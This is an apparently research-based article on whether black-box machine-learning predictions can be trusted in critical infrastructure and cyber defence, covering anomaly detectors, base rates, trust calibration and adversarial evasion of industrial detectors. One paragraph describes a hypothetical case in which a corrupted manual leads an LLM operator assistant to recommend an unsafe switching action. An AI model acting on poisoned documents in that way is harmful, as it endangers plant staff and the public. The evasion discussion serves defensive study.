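# Robustness, explainability and federated learning as grounds for trusting black-box AI in critical infrastructure and cybersecurity

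## What are black-box predictions used for in infrastructure and cyber defence?

Critical infrastructure is the set of systems whose failure would seriously harm a society, such as electricity, water, transport and communications. The companies that run these systems, and the security teams that defend them, increasingly use machine-learning models, which are programs that derive their own rules from past data. They use these models to estimate tomorrow's electricity demand, predict the month in which a generator is likely to fail, and detect whether a burst of network traffic comes from an intruder. Many of the models are black boxes, meaning that users cannot follow how an input leads to an output. Operators must therefore decide whether to act on a prediction without being able to check the reasoning behind it. Researchers have proposed three remedies: robustness methods, which are meant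 to keep models reliable under attack and change; explainability methods, which are meant to show people what a prediction is based on; and federated learning, which lets several organisations train one model without pooling their sensitive data.

### The levels of a plant and the models at each

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment, whereas information technology (IT) handles a company's mail, accounts and documents. The main part of OT is the industrial control system (ICS), which consists of sensors that measure a physical process, actuators such as valves and pumps that change it, and controllers that read the sensors and command the actuators. Engineers usually describe a plant with the Purdue model, which arranges its devices and networks in levels, from the physical process at the bottom to the corporate office at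 the top. The table below follows joint guidance from December 2025, in which CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian government cyber-security agencies, matched these levels with uses of AI.

| Purdue level | What it contains | Typical use of models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Source of the data on which models train |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing and holding a safe state |
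| 2 | Supervision of one process or line, including operators' screens | Early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Supervision of a whole site, including the databases that store its history | Predictive maintenance, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models for office workflows, threat detection on combined IT and OT data |

*State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025), the annual survey of the SANS Institute, a security-training organisation, also includes a level 3.5, a buffer zone of relay servers between the plant and the office. It describes security as generally most mature in corporate IT and minimal at level 0, the level of physical equipment such as turbines and breakers, where a security failure has the worst consequences.

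An anomaly detector, common at the lower levels, learns what normal operation looks like and flags departures from it. A predictive-maintenance model uses vibration, temperature and service records to estimate when a machine will need repair. In a fictional business case by CISA and ASD's ACSC, a company wants to predict generator failures 30 days ahead but risks replacing good equipment too early. Grid companies use load forecasting in control centres and trading offices to estimate demand for the coming hours or days from past demand, the weather and the calendar. If the forecast is poor, the operator pays for reserve power it doesn't use or, in worse cases, has too little power to meet demand.

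In cyber defence, an intrusion detection system raises an alarm when network, computer or process data suggest an attack. A model that monitors a network typically takes as input quantities that an engineer has constructed, such as the number of connections per minute. These quantities are less closely related to each other than the flows and levels of a physical process are. Malware classifiers are trained on large collections of labelled files to sort files into harmful and harmless, or into families of harmful software. They run mostly on ordinary computers, which include the workstations that engineers use to program the controllers.

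The newest use is alert triage. A large language model reads the alarms that other tools produce, gathers related records, and suggests which alarms a human analyst should open first. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review from the Australian research agency CSIRO, described a hypothetical failure at an electricity transmission company. The company buys an assistant that consults manuals, incident tickets and vendor advisories. An attacker corrupts one of those documents, the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action, and a tired operator under time pressure accepts it because it looks like standard procedure. The example shows that a model with no direct connection to a valve or breaker can still affect the equipment through the person who follows its advice.

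### Two reasons why nobody can look inside

People use "black box" in two senses, and the difference matters because the cures are different.

A model can be too complex to follow. Compare an older tool, the Weibull analysis with which grid engineers estimate the remaining life of transformers and circuit breakers. As Yigit, Ferrag and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and LLMs for Critical Infrastructure Protection*, set it out, the risk that a component of age t fails in the next moment is

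λ(t) = (β/α)(t/α)^(β−1)

where α stretches or shrinks the time scale and β fixes the trend. If β is above 1 the risk grows with age, if it is below 1 the risk falls. An engineer who doubts the forecast has two numbers to argue about, and both have a physical meaning. A deep neural network that does the same job from sensor data may have thousands or millions of numbers, none of which means anything alone. Publishing all of them would not help the engineer much.

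A model can also be proprietary. The vendor keeps its structure, training data or update schedule secret, and the buyer sees only the outputs. Even a simple model can be hidden this way. CISA and ASD's ACSC report that some OT devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work. They warn that if the vendor is secretive, the buyer may not know about functions that open outside connections or alter engineering workflows.

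Commercial products are often black boxes in both senses, because their models are both secret and complex. A vendor that has trained an expensive deep network on many customers' data doesn't want rivals to copy it, and the customers may not want their data described. The vendor can also argue, with some justification, that an attacker who obtained the model could practise against it. A contract that forces disclosure doesn't make the model any less complex, and a technique for explaining complex models may need access that the vendor refuses. Much academic work ignores this access problem. For example, Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, assume that the plant operator can fully observe the detector's inputs, outputs and parameters. Thapa and colleagues count such assumptions among the main mismatches between AI-security research and infrastructure,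 where operators depend on models that vendors control.

### A detector in a water-treatment plant

A water-treatment plant might store raw water in a tank. A valve lets water in, a pump moves it to the filters, and a sensor measures the level. A controller opens the valve when the level is low and closes it when the level is high. An intruder with access to the control network could wait until the tank starts to fill, then freeze the level reading at its low value. The controller would leave the valve open and the tank would overflow, while the operators' screens showed a low, steady level.

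A common defence, which Fung and colleagues describe, is a detector that predicts the plant's next state. It works in four steps, say once a second:

1. It takes a window of recent states, x(t−h) to x(t−1), where each state holds the values of all sensors and actuators at one moment.
2. From this window it predicts the next state, x̂(t).
3. It compares the prediction with the state x(t) that the plant then reports, and combines the differences over all sensors and actuators into one error.
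4. If the error exceeds a threshold, it raises an alarm.

Suppose the real level rises by half a millimetre a second while the valve is open and the pump is off. The detector has learned this relation from normal operation, so after a reading of 500 millimetres it predicts 500.5. The frozen sensor reports 500 again. With a threshold of 5 millimetres, no single error is large enough to trigger the alarm. A detector that adds up its errors reaches the threshold after ten seconds, because the steady error accumulates while random sensor noise largely cancels out. A lower threshold catches attacks sooner but also raises more false alarms.

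For a single tank, simple arithmetic about inflow and outflow can replace a neural network. Engineers also build detectors from physical equations or explicit rules ("if the valve is open and the pump is off, the level rises"), and the alarms from these detectors are easier to interpret. But writing the equations requires a strong understanding of the process, and somebody has to write and maintain rules for every interaction in the plant. A learned detector needs only recordings of the plant running normally. It doesn't need examples of attacks, which are rarely recorded and may look nothing like the next attack. The usual designs are convolutional networks, which detect patterns in fixed-length stretches of data, and recurrent networks (GRUs and LSTMs), which carry a memory forward from one moment to the next.

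The drawback is that the alarm is vague. The detector indicates only that the plant as a whole looks wrong, and Fung and colleagues point out that most proposals stop there. The operator can't simply look for the strangest reading to find the false one. The controller has already reacted to the false level, so accurate flow and pressure readings further along may look odd too.

### The recordings on which researchers judge such detectors

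Researchers cannot attack a city's water supply to test a detector, so they rely on a few public data sets. Two of the most common are SWaT (Secure Water Treatment) and WADI (Water Distribution), which both come from working water systems in Singapore. Each consists of two recordings of sensor and actuator values. Researchers train their detectors on the first, which shows normal operation. During the second, the system's operators carried out attacks one after another, changing the value of one or more sensors or actuators for a fixed time and recording how the water, pumps and valves responded. Labels give the start, end and location of every attack.

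The version of SWaT that Fung and colleagues used contains 32 attacks, and WADI contains 15. Some attacks change several values at once, so the 47 attacks amount to 67 separate manipulations, 43 in SWaT and 24 in WADI. The great strength of these data is that the physical response is real, and the labels allow exact scoring of a detector. Still, 47 attacks on two systems are weak evidence for claims about industrial plants in general. To get more variety, Fung and colleagues generated 286 further anomalies in a simulator of a chemical process.

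A recording made to include attacks contains far more of them than will ever occur at a plant, which changes what a good score on that recording means.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the detector in the water plant makes one decision a second, or 86,400 a day. It raises a false alarm in 0.1% of normal seconds and catches 99% of the seconds that belong to an attack, which is very good by the standards of most classifiers. Suppose also that one second in 100,000 belongs to an attack.

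On an average day the normal seconds produce about 86 false alarms. Attack seconds number 0.86 a day on average, and the detector catches 0.855 of them. The share of alarms that are real is therefore

0.855 / (0.855 + 86.4) ≈ 0.0098

or about 1%. This is the base-rate problem. When the thing one looks for is rare enough, even a small error rate on the huge number of normal cases swamps the correct detections.

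Catching more attacks would hardly help. Even if the detector caught every attack second, only 1% of its alarms would be real. For half of them to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to about one normal second in 100,000. If the original detector ran on a test recording in which one second in ten belongs to an attack, about 99% of its alarms would be real, even with the same false-alarm and catch rates. A paper could report that figure honestly, but a buyer who expected anything like it in a plant would be badly misled.

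The assumed attack rate is, if anything, too high. One attack second in 100,000 corresponds to a single fifteen-minute attack roughly every three years, and many plants will see none. The calculation counts each second of an alarm separately, whereas an operator would see a minute-long alarm from a dirty sensor as one event. Grouping the seconds into events reduces the workload to between one and two false events a day, if every false alarm lasts a minute. It does not improve the odds that an alarm is real, because the attack also becomes a single event. Over those three years the operator would face some 1,500 false events and one real one. CISA and ASD's ACSC therefore want operators to know how a system's false positives compare with the base rate of true ones, which benchmark accuracy does not show.

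### What the errors cost

A detector can fail its users in three ways, and the bills are of different kinds.

A missed attack can lead to physical harm. Yigit and colleagues report that in December 2015, attackers who had entered Ukrainian electricity companies through phishing emails caused a six-hour power cut, the first known to result from a cyber attack. In 2019, a former employee of a Kansas water company gained remote control of its system and tampered with drinking water treatment. Less dramatic incidents are more common. Of the 330 professionals Christopher surveyed, 22% reported a security incident in their industrial systems within a year. About 40% of the incidents disrupted operations, and 8% put physical safety or reliability at risk.

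A false alarm does little harm if a person glances at it and moves on, but a great deal if it stops the plant. The SANS Institute explains that operators cannot restart a physical process as they would an office computer, because they have to confirm the state of the devices, check the process and coordinate with the people responsible for safety. As a rough rule from the earlier arithmetic, if only 1% of alarms are real, shutting down automatically on every alarm is worthwhile only when an unstopped attack would do about a hundred times as much harm as a needless shutdown. A chlorine dosing pump might meet that condition, but a tank that might overflow onto a concrete floor hardly would. In most plants it is more sensible to send the alarm to a person, although people who have dismissed 86 alarms a day for a month will probably dismiss the next one too. Using the detector well requires calibrated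 trust, meaning reliance that rises and falls with how reliable the system is, but a stream of false alarms teaches operators to ignore it altogether.

Slow diagnosis is the remaining problem. An operator who knows that something is wrong but not which sensor or valve to suspect must either search the plant or shut down more of it than necessary. Christopher's survey figures show that respondents detected about half of their incidents within 24 hours, but 19% took more than a month to remedy. The survey does not separate finding the cause from repairing the damage, and restarting physical equipment surely accounts for much of the delay, so opaque models should not be blamed for it. Still, the figures suggest that a faster alarm alone would save less time than one might hope.

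### How widely organisations use these models

Estimates of adoption run from under 8% to over 60%, mostly because the surveys ask different questions. Vendors paid for nearly all of them.

Takepoint Research conducted the survey closest to this subject. Its sponsors were the trade publication Industrial Cyber and two sellers of industrial security products, Nozomi Networks and BlastWave. According to Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026), 87.7% of respondents were using, testing or planning AI for OT security, but only 7.9% had deployed it for more than one security function. The most common uses were threat detection and alerting (33.8%), network monitoring and anomaly detection (31.5%), and incident response and triage (22.2%). Only 11.9% had formally mapped which AI-driven decisions could affect physical processes, safety systems or the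 continuity of operations. The announcement gives no sample size. The sponsors benefit if demand appears widespread, so the low deployment figure is more believable than the 87.7%.

Cisco's *2026 State of Industrial AI Report* (2026), produced with Sapio Research, reports that 61% of organisations are "actively deploying AI at scale". This figure adds the 41% with broad deployment across several sites to the 20% with mature deployment. The more than 1,000 respondents work at companies with over $100 million in annual revenue, and the question covered every use of AI in industrial operations, from quality inspection to logistics. The 61% is higher than the 7.9% mostly because it counts any AI use in large industrial firms, while the 7.9% counts only AI use across several security functions in OT.

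The research company Censuswide surveyed 600 security professionals in British critical infrastructure for the security firm Bridewell. According to Computer Weekly's *AI makes debut in Bridewell cyber security in CNI report*, 36% use AI to automate incident response and 35% use it to hunt for threats. The sample included government departments and financial firms, so much of this use is in office IT.

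Public statistics don't come from companies selling AI products, but they are less detailed. A utility that uses AI only to summarise documents counts the same as one that uses it to monitor its pumps. In the European Union, 34% of electricity and utilities companies used at least one AI technology in 2025, compared with 20% of all companies, according to data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*. The figure for electricity, gas and water supply was 9% in 2021, according to Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises*, though the two categories may not match exactly.

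Several security vendors, including Acronis, Dragos and OPSWAT, sponsored Christopher's survey. Only 49% of respondents had any detection designed for OT, with or without machine learning, and 10% had full visibility at level 2, where operators supervise the process. A plant that records little at that level has little data for training a detector. None of these surveys establishes how many of the models in use are black boxes, or how many can operate equipment such as valves without human involvement.

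For the water plant, robustness research is meant to produce a detector that an intruder cannot evade with carefully chosen readings and that stays accurate as pumps wear and seasons change. Explainability methods are meant to help the operator trace an alarm to the right sensor or valve. Federated learning is intended to let many utilities train a shared model while each keeps its process data on its own systems.

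## When is it reasonable to trust a black-box prediction?

Operators take a risk whether they act on an alarm that nobody can check or ignore it. Psychologists studied this choice in cockpits, on ships and in paper mills long before control rooms used machine learning. They distinguished several things that people commonly call trust.

### Trust, trustworthiness, reliance and acceptance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a machine or another person will help someone reach a goal when they are uncertain and have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour. The operator of the water plant relies on the detector when she closes a valve because it raised an alarm, and also when she carries on with other work because it did not. Trustworthiness is the set of properties of the system that justify relying on it, however anybody feels about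 it. Acceptance is the willingness of an organisation, a regulator or the public to have the system in use.

An operator can trust a tool without relying on it, for example because they have no time to switch it on or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves (Lee and See). Conversely, in *On the Establishment of Trust*, a paper on AI in critical infrastructure, Lipps and Sinthungu (2026) observe that people often follow a model's output because their organisation expects it, without believing that the model is reliable. How often staff follow a model is therefore weak evidence that they trust it, and it doesn't show whether the model deserves trust.

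### Misuse, disuse and calibration

Lee and See use two cases to explain calibration, the match between a person's trust and what the machine can do. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty left a faulty navigation system in charge until the ship ran aground, while some paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) had already named these two errors misuse, which is relying on automation too much, and disuse, which is neglecting it. They added a third term, abuse, for when designers and managers automate a task without regard for the people around it, leaving the operator with whatever work the machine doesn't do.

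According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms are a common cause of disuse and often arise because whoever set the alarm threshold ignored how rare the dangerous event is. The water plant's detector, with its 86 false alarms a day, is an example.

Besides good calibration on average, Lee and See ask for resolution, meaning that trust should differ noticeably between a good system and a poor one, and specificity, meaning that it should depend on the particular function and moment. The same detector shows why specificity matters. The chance of an attack is about 1 in 100 when it raises an alarm and about 1 in 10 million when it is silent, because it misses only 0.0086 attack seconds a day among some 86,300 silent ones. The operator should therefore doubt the alarms but rely on the silence, and she cannot sensibly answer a survey that asks whether she "trusts the detector". These figures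 hold only while intruders don't know how to keep the detector silent.

Hiring suspicious people would not solve the problem. In an experiment that Lee and See cite, people who scored high for complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while the others detected 18.7%. One experiment doesn't prove much, but the result fits research on trust between people, which has found that trusting people are no more gullible than the rest and sometimes judge others better.

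What people know about a machine also affects how stable their trust is. Lee and See distinguish its performance (what it has done so far), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why somebody built it). Trust based on only one of these can collapse quickly. The operator of a black box can't see its process, and if a secretive vendor also hides much of its purpose, she can judge it only by its performance. One embarrassing error may then make her stop using a good detector.

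### When trust is warranted

Calibration describes how much someone trusts a system. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2021) focuses more on why they trust it. The paper argues that people trust an AI model to meet a particular expectation, which it calls a contract, rather than trusting the model in general, and that anyone discussing trust should state the contract. For the water plant, the contract might be that the detector raises an alarm within a minute of any false level reading. The detector is trustworthy with respect to this contract if it can do so.

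On their account, trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. They propose a test in which an experimenter measures people's trust, makes the model better or worse, and measures their trust again. If operators trust the detector because of its elegant display, their trust will stay the same when the experimenter makes the model worse, so it was never warranted, even if the model had been excellent all along and nobody had been harmed. The definition helps buyers, who can easily confuse a polished display with a good model because the same large budget often pays for both.

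Jacovi and colleagues describe two sources of warranted trust. Intrinsic trust comes from the model's reasoning. The user has to understand how the model actually reached its output, and that reasoning has to match what the user already considers sound. An explanation therefore can't justify this kind of trust for someone who doesn't know what sound reasoning about the plant looks like. Extrinsic trust comes from the model's behaviour, such as its results on a test set or in service. It is warranted only if the test cases resemble those the user will meet later, conditions don't change much in the meantime, and the score measures what the contract requires.

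### The argument for the three remedies

Surveys of trustworthy AI tend to list the properties a system should have without spelling out how the list leads to a justified decision. Kowald, Scher and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing and evaluating trustworthy AI*, put robustness, explainability and privacy in separate requirements, alongside others such as fairness and accountability. Kshirsagar, in *Trustworthy AI for Safety-Critical Perception and Decision Systems*, makes a stronger claim: explainability is "a prerequisite for deployment" where lives are at stake, and it reinforces robustness and human oversight. The same article presents federated learning as a promising way around obstacles to sharing medical data. Applied to an operator in a control room, the reasoning would go like this:

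1. An operator may act on a prediction only with good reason to expect that it is right, or that acting on it will be harmless if it is wrong.
2. A black box gives no such reason by itself, because nobody can follow how it reached the prediction.
3. Robustness, explanation and federated training each supply part of the missing reason.
4. Together these parts are sufficient.
5. An operator may therefore act on the predictions of a black box that has all three.

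The demand for good reason is fair as long as it varies with the stakes, since sending someone to look at a tank takes less evidence than shutting down a plant. The clause about harmless errors is easy to overlook but probably covers many cases in practice. If an alarm leads only to a two-minute walk to read a gauge, the operator can act on it without any of the three remedies. Jacovi and colleagues would say this hardly involves trust, because she has nothing to lose. But relying on a silent detector means doing nothing, which is harmless only if something else would stop the tank from overflowing.

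The argument goes wrong where it treats the three methods as parts of one reason. They serve different relations of trust, between different parties.

| Method | Who trusts whom or what | What they expect | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | The operator trusts a prediction while an attacker may be interfering | Interference within stated limits will not change the prediction | Whether the prediction was right to begin with |
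| Explanation | The operator trusts this particular prediction | It rests on readings that make sense for this plant | How often such predictions are right |
| Federated training | A data owner trusts the other participants | They will not see its raw data | Whether the resulting model is any good |

Robustness is relative to a threat model, which specifies what an attacker knows, can change and wants. A robust prediction stays the same under the attacks the threat model covers, but it can still be wrong. For example, a useless detector that never raises an alarm is perfectly robust, because no manipulation of the sensors can change its output.

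An explanation applies to the specific alarm an operator is looking at. If it attributes the alarm to the tank's level sensor, and she knows that the inlet valve has been open for ten minutes without the level changing, it gives her a reason to believe the alarm, which no test score could do. She still doesn't know how many similar alarms were false.

In federated learning, utilities train a shared model by sending a coordinator model updates instead of their data. This keeps each utility's data private from the others, but it does not directly give an operator a reason to believe the model's alarms. If training on twenty utilities' data makes the detector more accurate, her reason to believe an alarm is the detector's higher accuracy in tests. She would have the same reason if the utilities had copied all their data to one computer.

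Federated training therefore supports acceptance, because without it the utilities might refuse to take part and the model might not exist. That benefit cannot make up for a weakness in the operator's own reasons for trusting a prediction. The operator most needs ordinary accuracy, which is missing from the list and which none of the three methods guarantees.

### An accurate mystery and a clear failure

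Suppose a detector caught 99% of attack seconds in tests and half its alarms were real, but nobody, including the vendor, can explain its alarms. If the test conditions resembled those in the plant, the operator has good reason to treat each alarm as serious. Because an alarm is as likely to be real as false, an immediate shutdown is worthwhile whenever an unstopped attack would do more harm than a needless shutdown. Without an explanation, though, she has to take the time to find the sensor giving false readings herself. She also has no warning when the detector starts to fail in a new way.

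Suppose a detector clearly and correctly explains what it computed for each alarm, but only 8 of its 100 alarms in a month are real. Acting on every alarm would be foolish. But suppose also that 90 of the alarms occur while staff are flushing the filters, that all 90 are false, and that the explanation for each points to the unusual flow that flushing causes. The operator can learn to discount those alarms. Of the remaining 10, 8 are real, so the detector is useful despite its poor overall score. Jacovi and colleagues make the same point with a model that does no better than a coin toss overall but is right more often on some kinds of case, which an explanation can reveal. However, an intruder who learned that the operator discounts these alarms would attack during a flush.

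Without such a pattern, the explanations would only show more clearly that the detector is bad, which gives nobody a reason to act on its next alarm. They can still help a company decide not to buy it, and Jacovi and colleagues count justified distrust among the proper aims of explanation.

The example of the accurate detector shows that an operator can reasonably rely on a model without an explanation if its test record is credible. The main philosophical dispute about black boxes is whether a test record alone can justify that reliance.

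### Is a tested record enough?

Some people think careful testing can justify trusting a prediction that nobody can explain, and their best examples come from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades although its mechanism remains uncertain. Surgeons, by contrast, harmed patients by relying on a plausible theory. They long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that they were wrong. If careful testing is a better guide than theory, refusing to use an accurate model because nobody can explain it may lead to avoidable deaths.

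Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend this attitude for medical AI with computational reliabilism, a theory that Durán and Formanek had earlier set out for computer simulations. On this theory, a person is justified in believing a result if the process that produced it gives trustworthy results most of the time, even if no human can follow the process. Durán and Jongsma adopt the theory's four kinds of evidence for reliability:

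- verification and validation, which compare the system's results with known solutions and with experimental data
- robustness analysis, which here means checking whether a result reflects the core of a model or is an accident of how someone built it, and has nothing to do with attackers
- a history of successful and unsuccessful uses
- the judgement of experts in the field

They also argue against relying on explanations, and against the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who would exclude black boxes from medicine. A common way to explain an opaque model is to build a second program that shows how the first one works. But users then need a reason to trust the second program too. It may ignore variables that matter, and a persuasive picture is no evidence that it doesn't. This is a strong objection to treating an explanation as proof, though it doesn't show that explanations are useless.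 *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an essay in the Hastings Center Report, replies that even approximate explanations can improve users' working understanding of a model and the accuracy of doctors who use it.

Durán and Jongsma's position is less radical than a summary of the theory suggests. They present the theory as needing no transparency, but later call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that a model is reliable. They also argue that a reliable prediction doesn't settle what to do. Two doctors may both believe a model's prediction of a dangerous infection in a premature baby, yet one may give antibiotics at once while the other waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Similarly, a plant manager who believes an alarm must still decide whether a shutdown would do more harm than the predicted problem.

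The difficulty for infrastructure is that an adequate record of attacks hardly ever exists. If a detector misses a share m of all attacks, the chance that it catches every one of n separate attacks is

(1 − m)^n

A detector that misses 6% of attacks would still have about one chance in twenty of catching all 47 attacks in the SWaT and WADI recordings, so even a perfect score on them is weak evidence for a miss rate much below 6%. To support a miss rate below 1% with the same confidence, the detector would have to catch 299 attacks in a row. A plant that is attacked once every three years would need about 900 years to collect that many. Three hundred similar plants could do so in three years by pooling their results. But Durán and Jongsma themselves note that a medical system's reliability varies from one hospital to another, and there is no reason to expect water plants to be more alike.

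Attackers make matters worse because they choose the cases. The formula assumes that future attacks resemble past ones, a condition that Jacovi and colleagues set for any test. But a competent intruder looks for attacks that the detector misses, so a detector that catches 99% of known attacks may catch none of those designed to evade it. Antibiotics are a closer comparison than aspirin, since bacteria evolve resistance and a drug's excellent record can become out of date. Lipps and Sinthungu likewise reject one-time certification for systems whose surroundings and threats keep changing.

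This reply defeats reliabilism only in some cases. A grid company can compare its load forecasts with meter readings every hour, or 8,760 times a year, and see whether the model has been accurate without knowing how it works. The water plant can measure its false-alarm rate within weeks, because it has millions of seconds of normal operation to count. For predictions like these, a good, up-to-date record seems sufficient for most purposes. It is not sufficient for missed attacks, and an explanation cannot simply replace it, because a missed attack produces no alarm to explain.

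A proof of robustness could cover some attacks that no one has yet tried, but only those within its threat model. Safeguards in the plant can also make the detector's errors less harmful. A mechanical float switch that shuts the inlet at a fixed level works even if the detector and every digital reading are wrong. With the switch in place, the operator can reasonably rely on the detector even though she can't verify that it is right when it raises no alarm.

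## Can a model withstand inputs chosen to deceive it?

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model err. In the best-known examples, an attacker changes a photograph's pixels too slightly for people to notice, yet the model names a different object. In the water plant, the equivalent is a set of sensor readings that hides an overflowing tank from the detector. In an office network, it might be a malicious file that a classifier passes as harmless.

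Small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in a model's output. Suppose a model adds up 10,000 values, and an attacker shifts each one enough to move the total by 0.001. If all the shifts push in the same direction, the total moves by 10. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out and move it by about 0.1. A model can therefore cope well with noisy sensors and still be easy to deceive.

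### What the attacker knows, can change and wants

The first part of a threat model is the attacker's knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the model's structure and parameters, and can calculate which change to an input would mislead it most. A black-box attacker lacks this knowledge but may be able to send the model trial inputs and observe its outputs. Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, assume that black-box attackers cannot send trial inputs in a plant, because a trial might raise the alarm.

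The threat model also states what the attacker can change. An intruder may control every reading that reaches the detector or only those from one pumping station, and may have seconds or weeks to prepare each change. (Attackers who can poison the training data may not need to alter later inputs at all.)

Attackers' aims differ too. *Trustworthy machine learning in the context of security and privacy* (Upreti, Lind and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes integrity attacks, which increase missed detections, from availability attacks, which increase false alarms. An intruder could add to the 86 false alarms a day from the water plant's detector to make staff stop relying on it.

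### Limits that photographs do not have

An attacker can set any pixel in a photograph to any colour and still have a photograph, but has less freedom to alter a program or an industrial plant. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) separates the problem space, which contains real objects such as programs, from the feature space, which contains the lists of numbers a model works on. A malware classifier might represent an app as a list of yes-or-no answers about what the app does. An attacker may calculate that changing "reads text messages" from yes to no would fool the classifier, but spyware that can't read text messages is useless. There is also usually no direct way to turn an altered list of numbers back into a working program.

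Pierazzi and colleagues name four constraints that any attack on real objects has to meet:

- The attacker can make only certain changes. Adding code, for example, is often easier than removing it.
- The altered object must still do its job.
- It must look normal to a person who inspects it.
- The changes must survive routine processing, such as a tool that deletes unused code.

Code that an attacker inserts into malware to add one harmless-looking feature also adds other features, some of which may look suspicious. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) lists these side effects among the reasons attacks on malware classifiers are much harder than attacks in other fields.

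Evasion attacks on malware classifiers are still practical. In a test on 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, Pierazzi and colleagues evaded a leading classifier and a version of it hardened against attack. Each evasive app took a few minutes on average to produce. The researchers also found that limiting the size of the change, as work on photographs usually does, matters less for programs, because a malicious app can grow considerably without arousing suspicion as long as it runs.

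Studies that ignore these constraints can overstate the danger. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) applied attacks from image research to models that monitor network traffic, but acknowledges that this produced broken packets. Packets are the small units in which networks carry data, and a real attacker gains nothing from broken ones.

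In a plant, sensor readings have to be consistent with each other and with their own recent values. An intruder who freezes a level reading would also have to falsify the flow reading to hide the contradiction, and the false flow reading may then disagree with a meter further upstream.

The protection this offers depends on what is metered. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) tested recorded attacks against physical and logical relations between readings. Of 35 attacks on SWaT, 20 broke at least one of nine such relations. On the distribution system WADI, only 3 of 14 did, because consumers' water use is not metered, so the researchers could not establish a reliable balance of water in and out. An intruder who knew the relations would try to avoid breaking them, so these figures are probably close to the best case for the defender.

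### How far detection fell in tests on plant data

Erba and colleagues ran the main early test of attacks under such constraints, against a detector built on an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input. After training on normal operation, the network reproduces normal readings well and abnormal ones badly, so a large error raises the alarm. The researchers used WADI, with 82 sensors, and BATADAL, a simulated water network with 43 sensor and actuator variables. They assumed the intruder was already disturbing the process and could alter some readings on their way to the detector.

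They compared three attackers. One knew the detector completely. Another knew only its general type and learned from recordings what normal readings look like. The third replayed readings from an earlier day. The table gives the detector's recall, the share of attack moments it caught.

| Attacker | Readings the attacker could alter | Recall on BATADAL | Recall on WADI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No concealment | None | 0.60 | 0.68 |
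| Knows the detector | All | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Knows the detector | Those of one controller | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Learns from recordings | All | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Learns from recordings | Those of one controller, while reading all | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Learns from recordings | Those of one controller, while reading only these | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Replays old readings | All | 0 | 0.07 |
| Replays old readings | Those of one controller | 0.36 | 0.64 |

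These results only partly support the vendors' argument that keeping a model secret protects it. Secrecy helped on WADI, where the attacker who knew nothing specific about the detector did clearly worse, but it made no difference on BATADAL. Restricting which readings the attacker could alter helped on both, though only slightly against a WADI attacker who knew the detector. In that case, altering 4 of the 82 sensors was enough to reduce recall to 0.12.

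Replaying old readings needs no machine learning, and it was the most effective method on BATADAL when the attacker controlled every reading. With partial control, it can make the attack easier to detect, because the old readings contradict the genuine ones around them. Erba and colleagues conclude that replay fails when the attacker controls less than 95% of the readings. Their figures don't quite support such a general rule, since replaying one controller's readings on BATADAL still cut the detector's recall from 0.60 to 0.36.

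The researchers also tried concealment on the running WADI system. The detector caught four of five manipulations of the process without concealment and none with it. They only simulated altering the readings, and they assumed the attacker controlled all of them. The trial showed that the calculations are fast enough for a live plant, but not how easily an intruder could gain that much access.

*Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2025) tested an attacker with full knowledge of the model. An attack counted as successful only if the model changed its answer and the altered readings still satisfied a relation learned from normal data. The paper's method succeeded on 91.2% of the SWaT samples and 25.6% of the WADI samples, whereas a standard attack that ignored the relation reached 32.8% and 1.0%. However, the relation was linear, which makes it a poor approximation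 of a plant's physics. A single alteration designed to work on many samples succeeded on 49.6% of SWaT samples. It was applied only to normal readings, so this figure measures how many false alarms an attacker could provoke, not how often an attacker could hide an attack.

*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi, 2026) assumes a much weaker attacker, who cannot see or query the detector and controls only the timing of their own network traffic. In tests on two sets of industrial traffic data and three types of classifier, detection fell for attacks that involve enough packets and hardly changed for the rest. An attacker who could query the detector succeeded more often but needed many queries, which a security team might notice.

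*Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) reports, in a review of recent work, that carefully optimised changes to inputs still defeat current detectors for industrial data.

Some protection has to come from outside the model. Erba and colleagues note that authenticating every sensor signal would eventually stop this kind of attack at the process level, though it would interfere with normal operations. Many plants are far from being able to do this. Malikussaid and Sutiyo (2025) explain in *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race* that industrial protocols such as Modbus, which dates from 1979, cannot check who sent a command. Even a digital signature doesn't help if the intruder has corrupted the sensor itself, because the sensor then signs false values.

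### Training on the worst case

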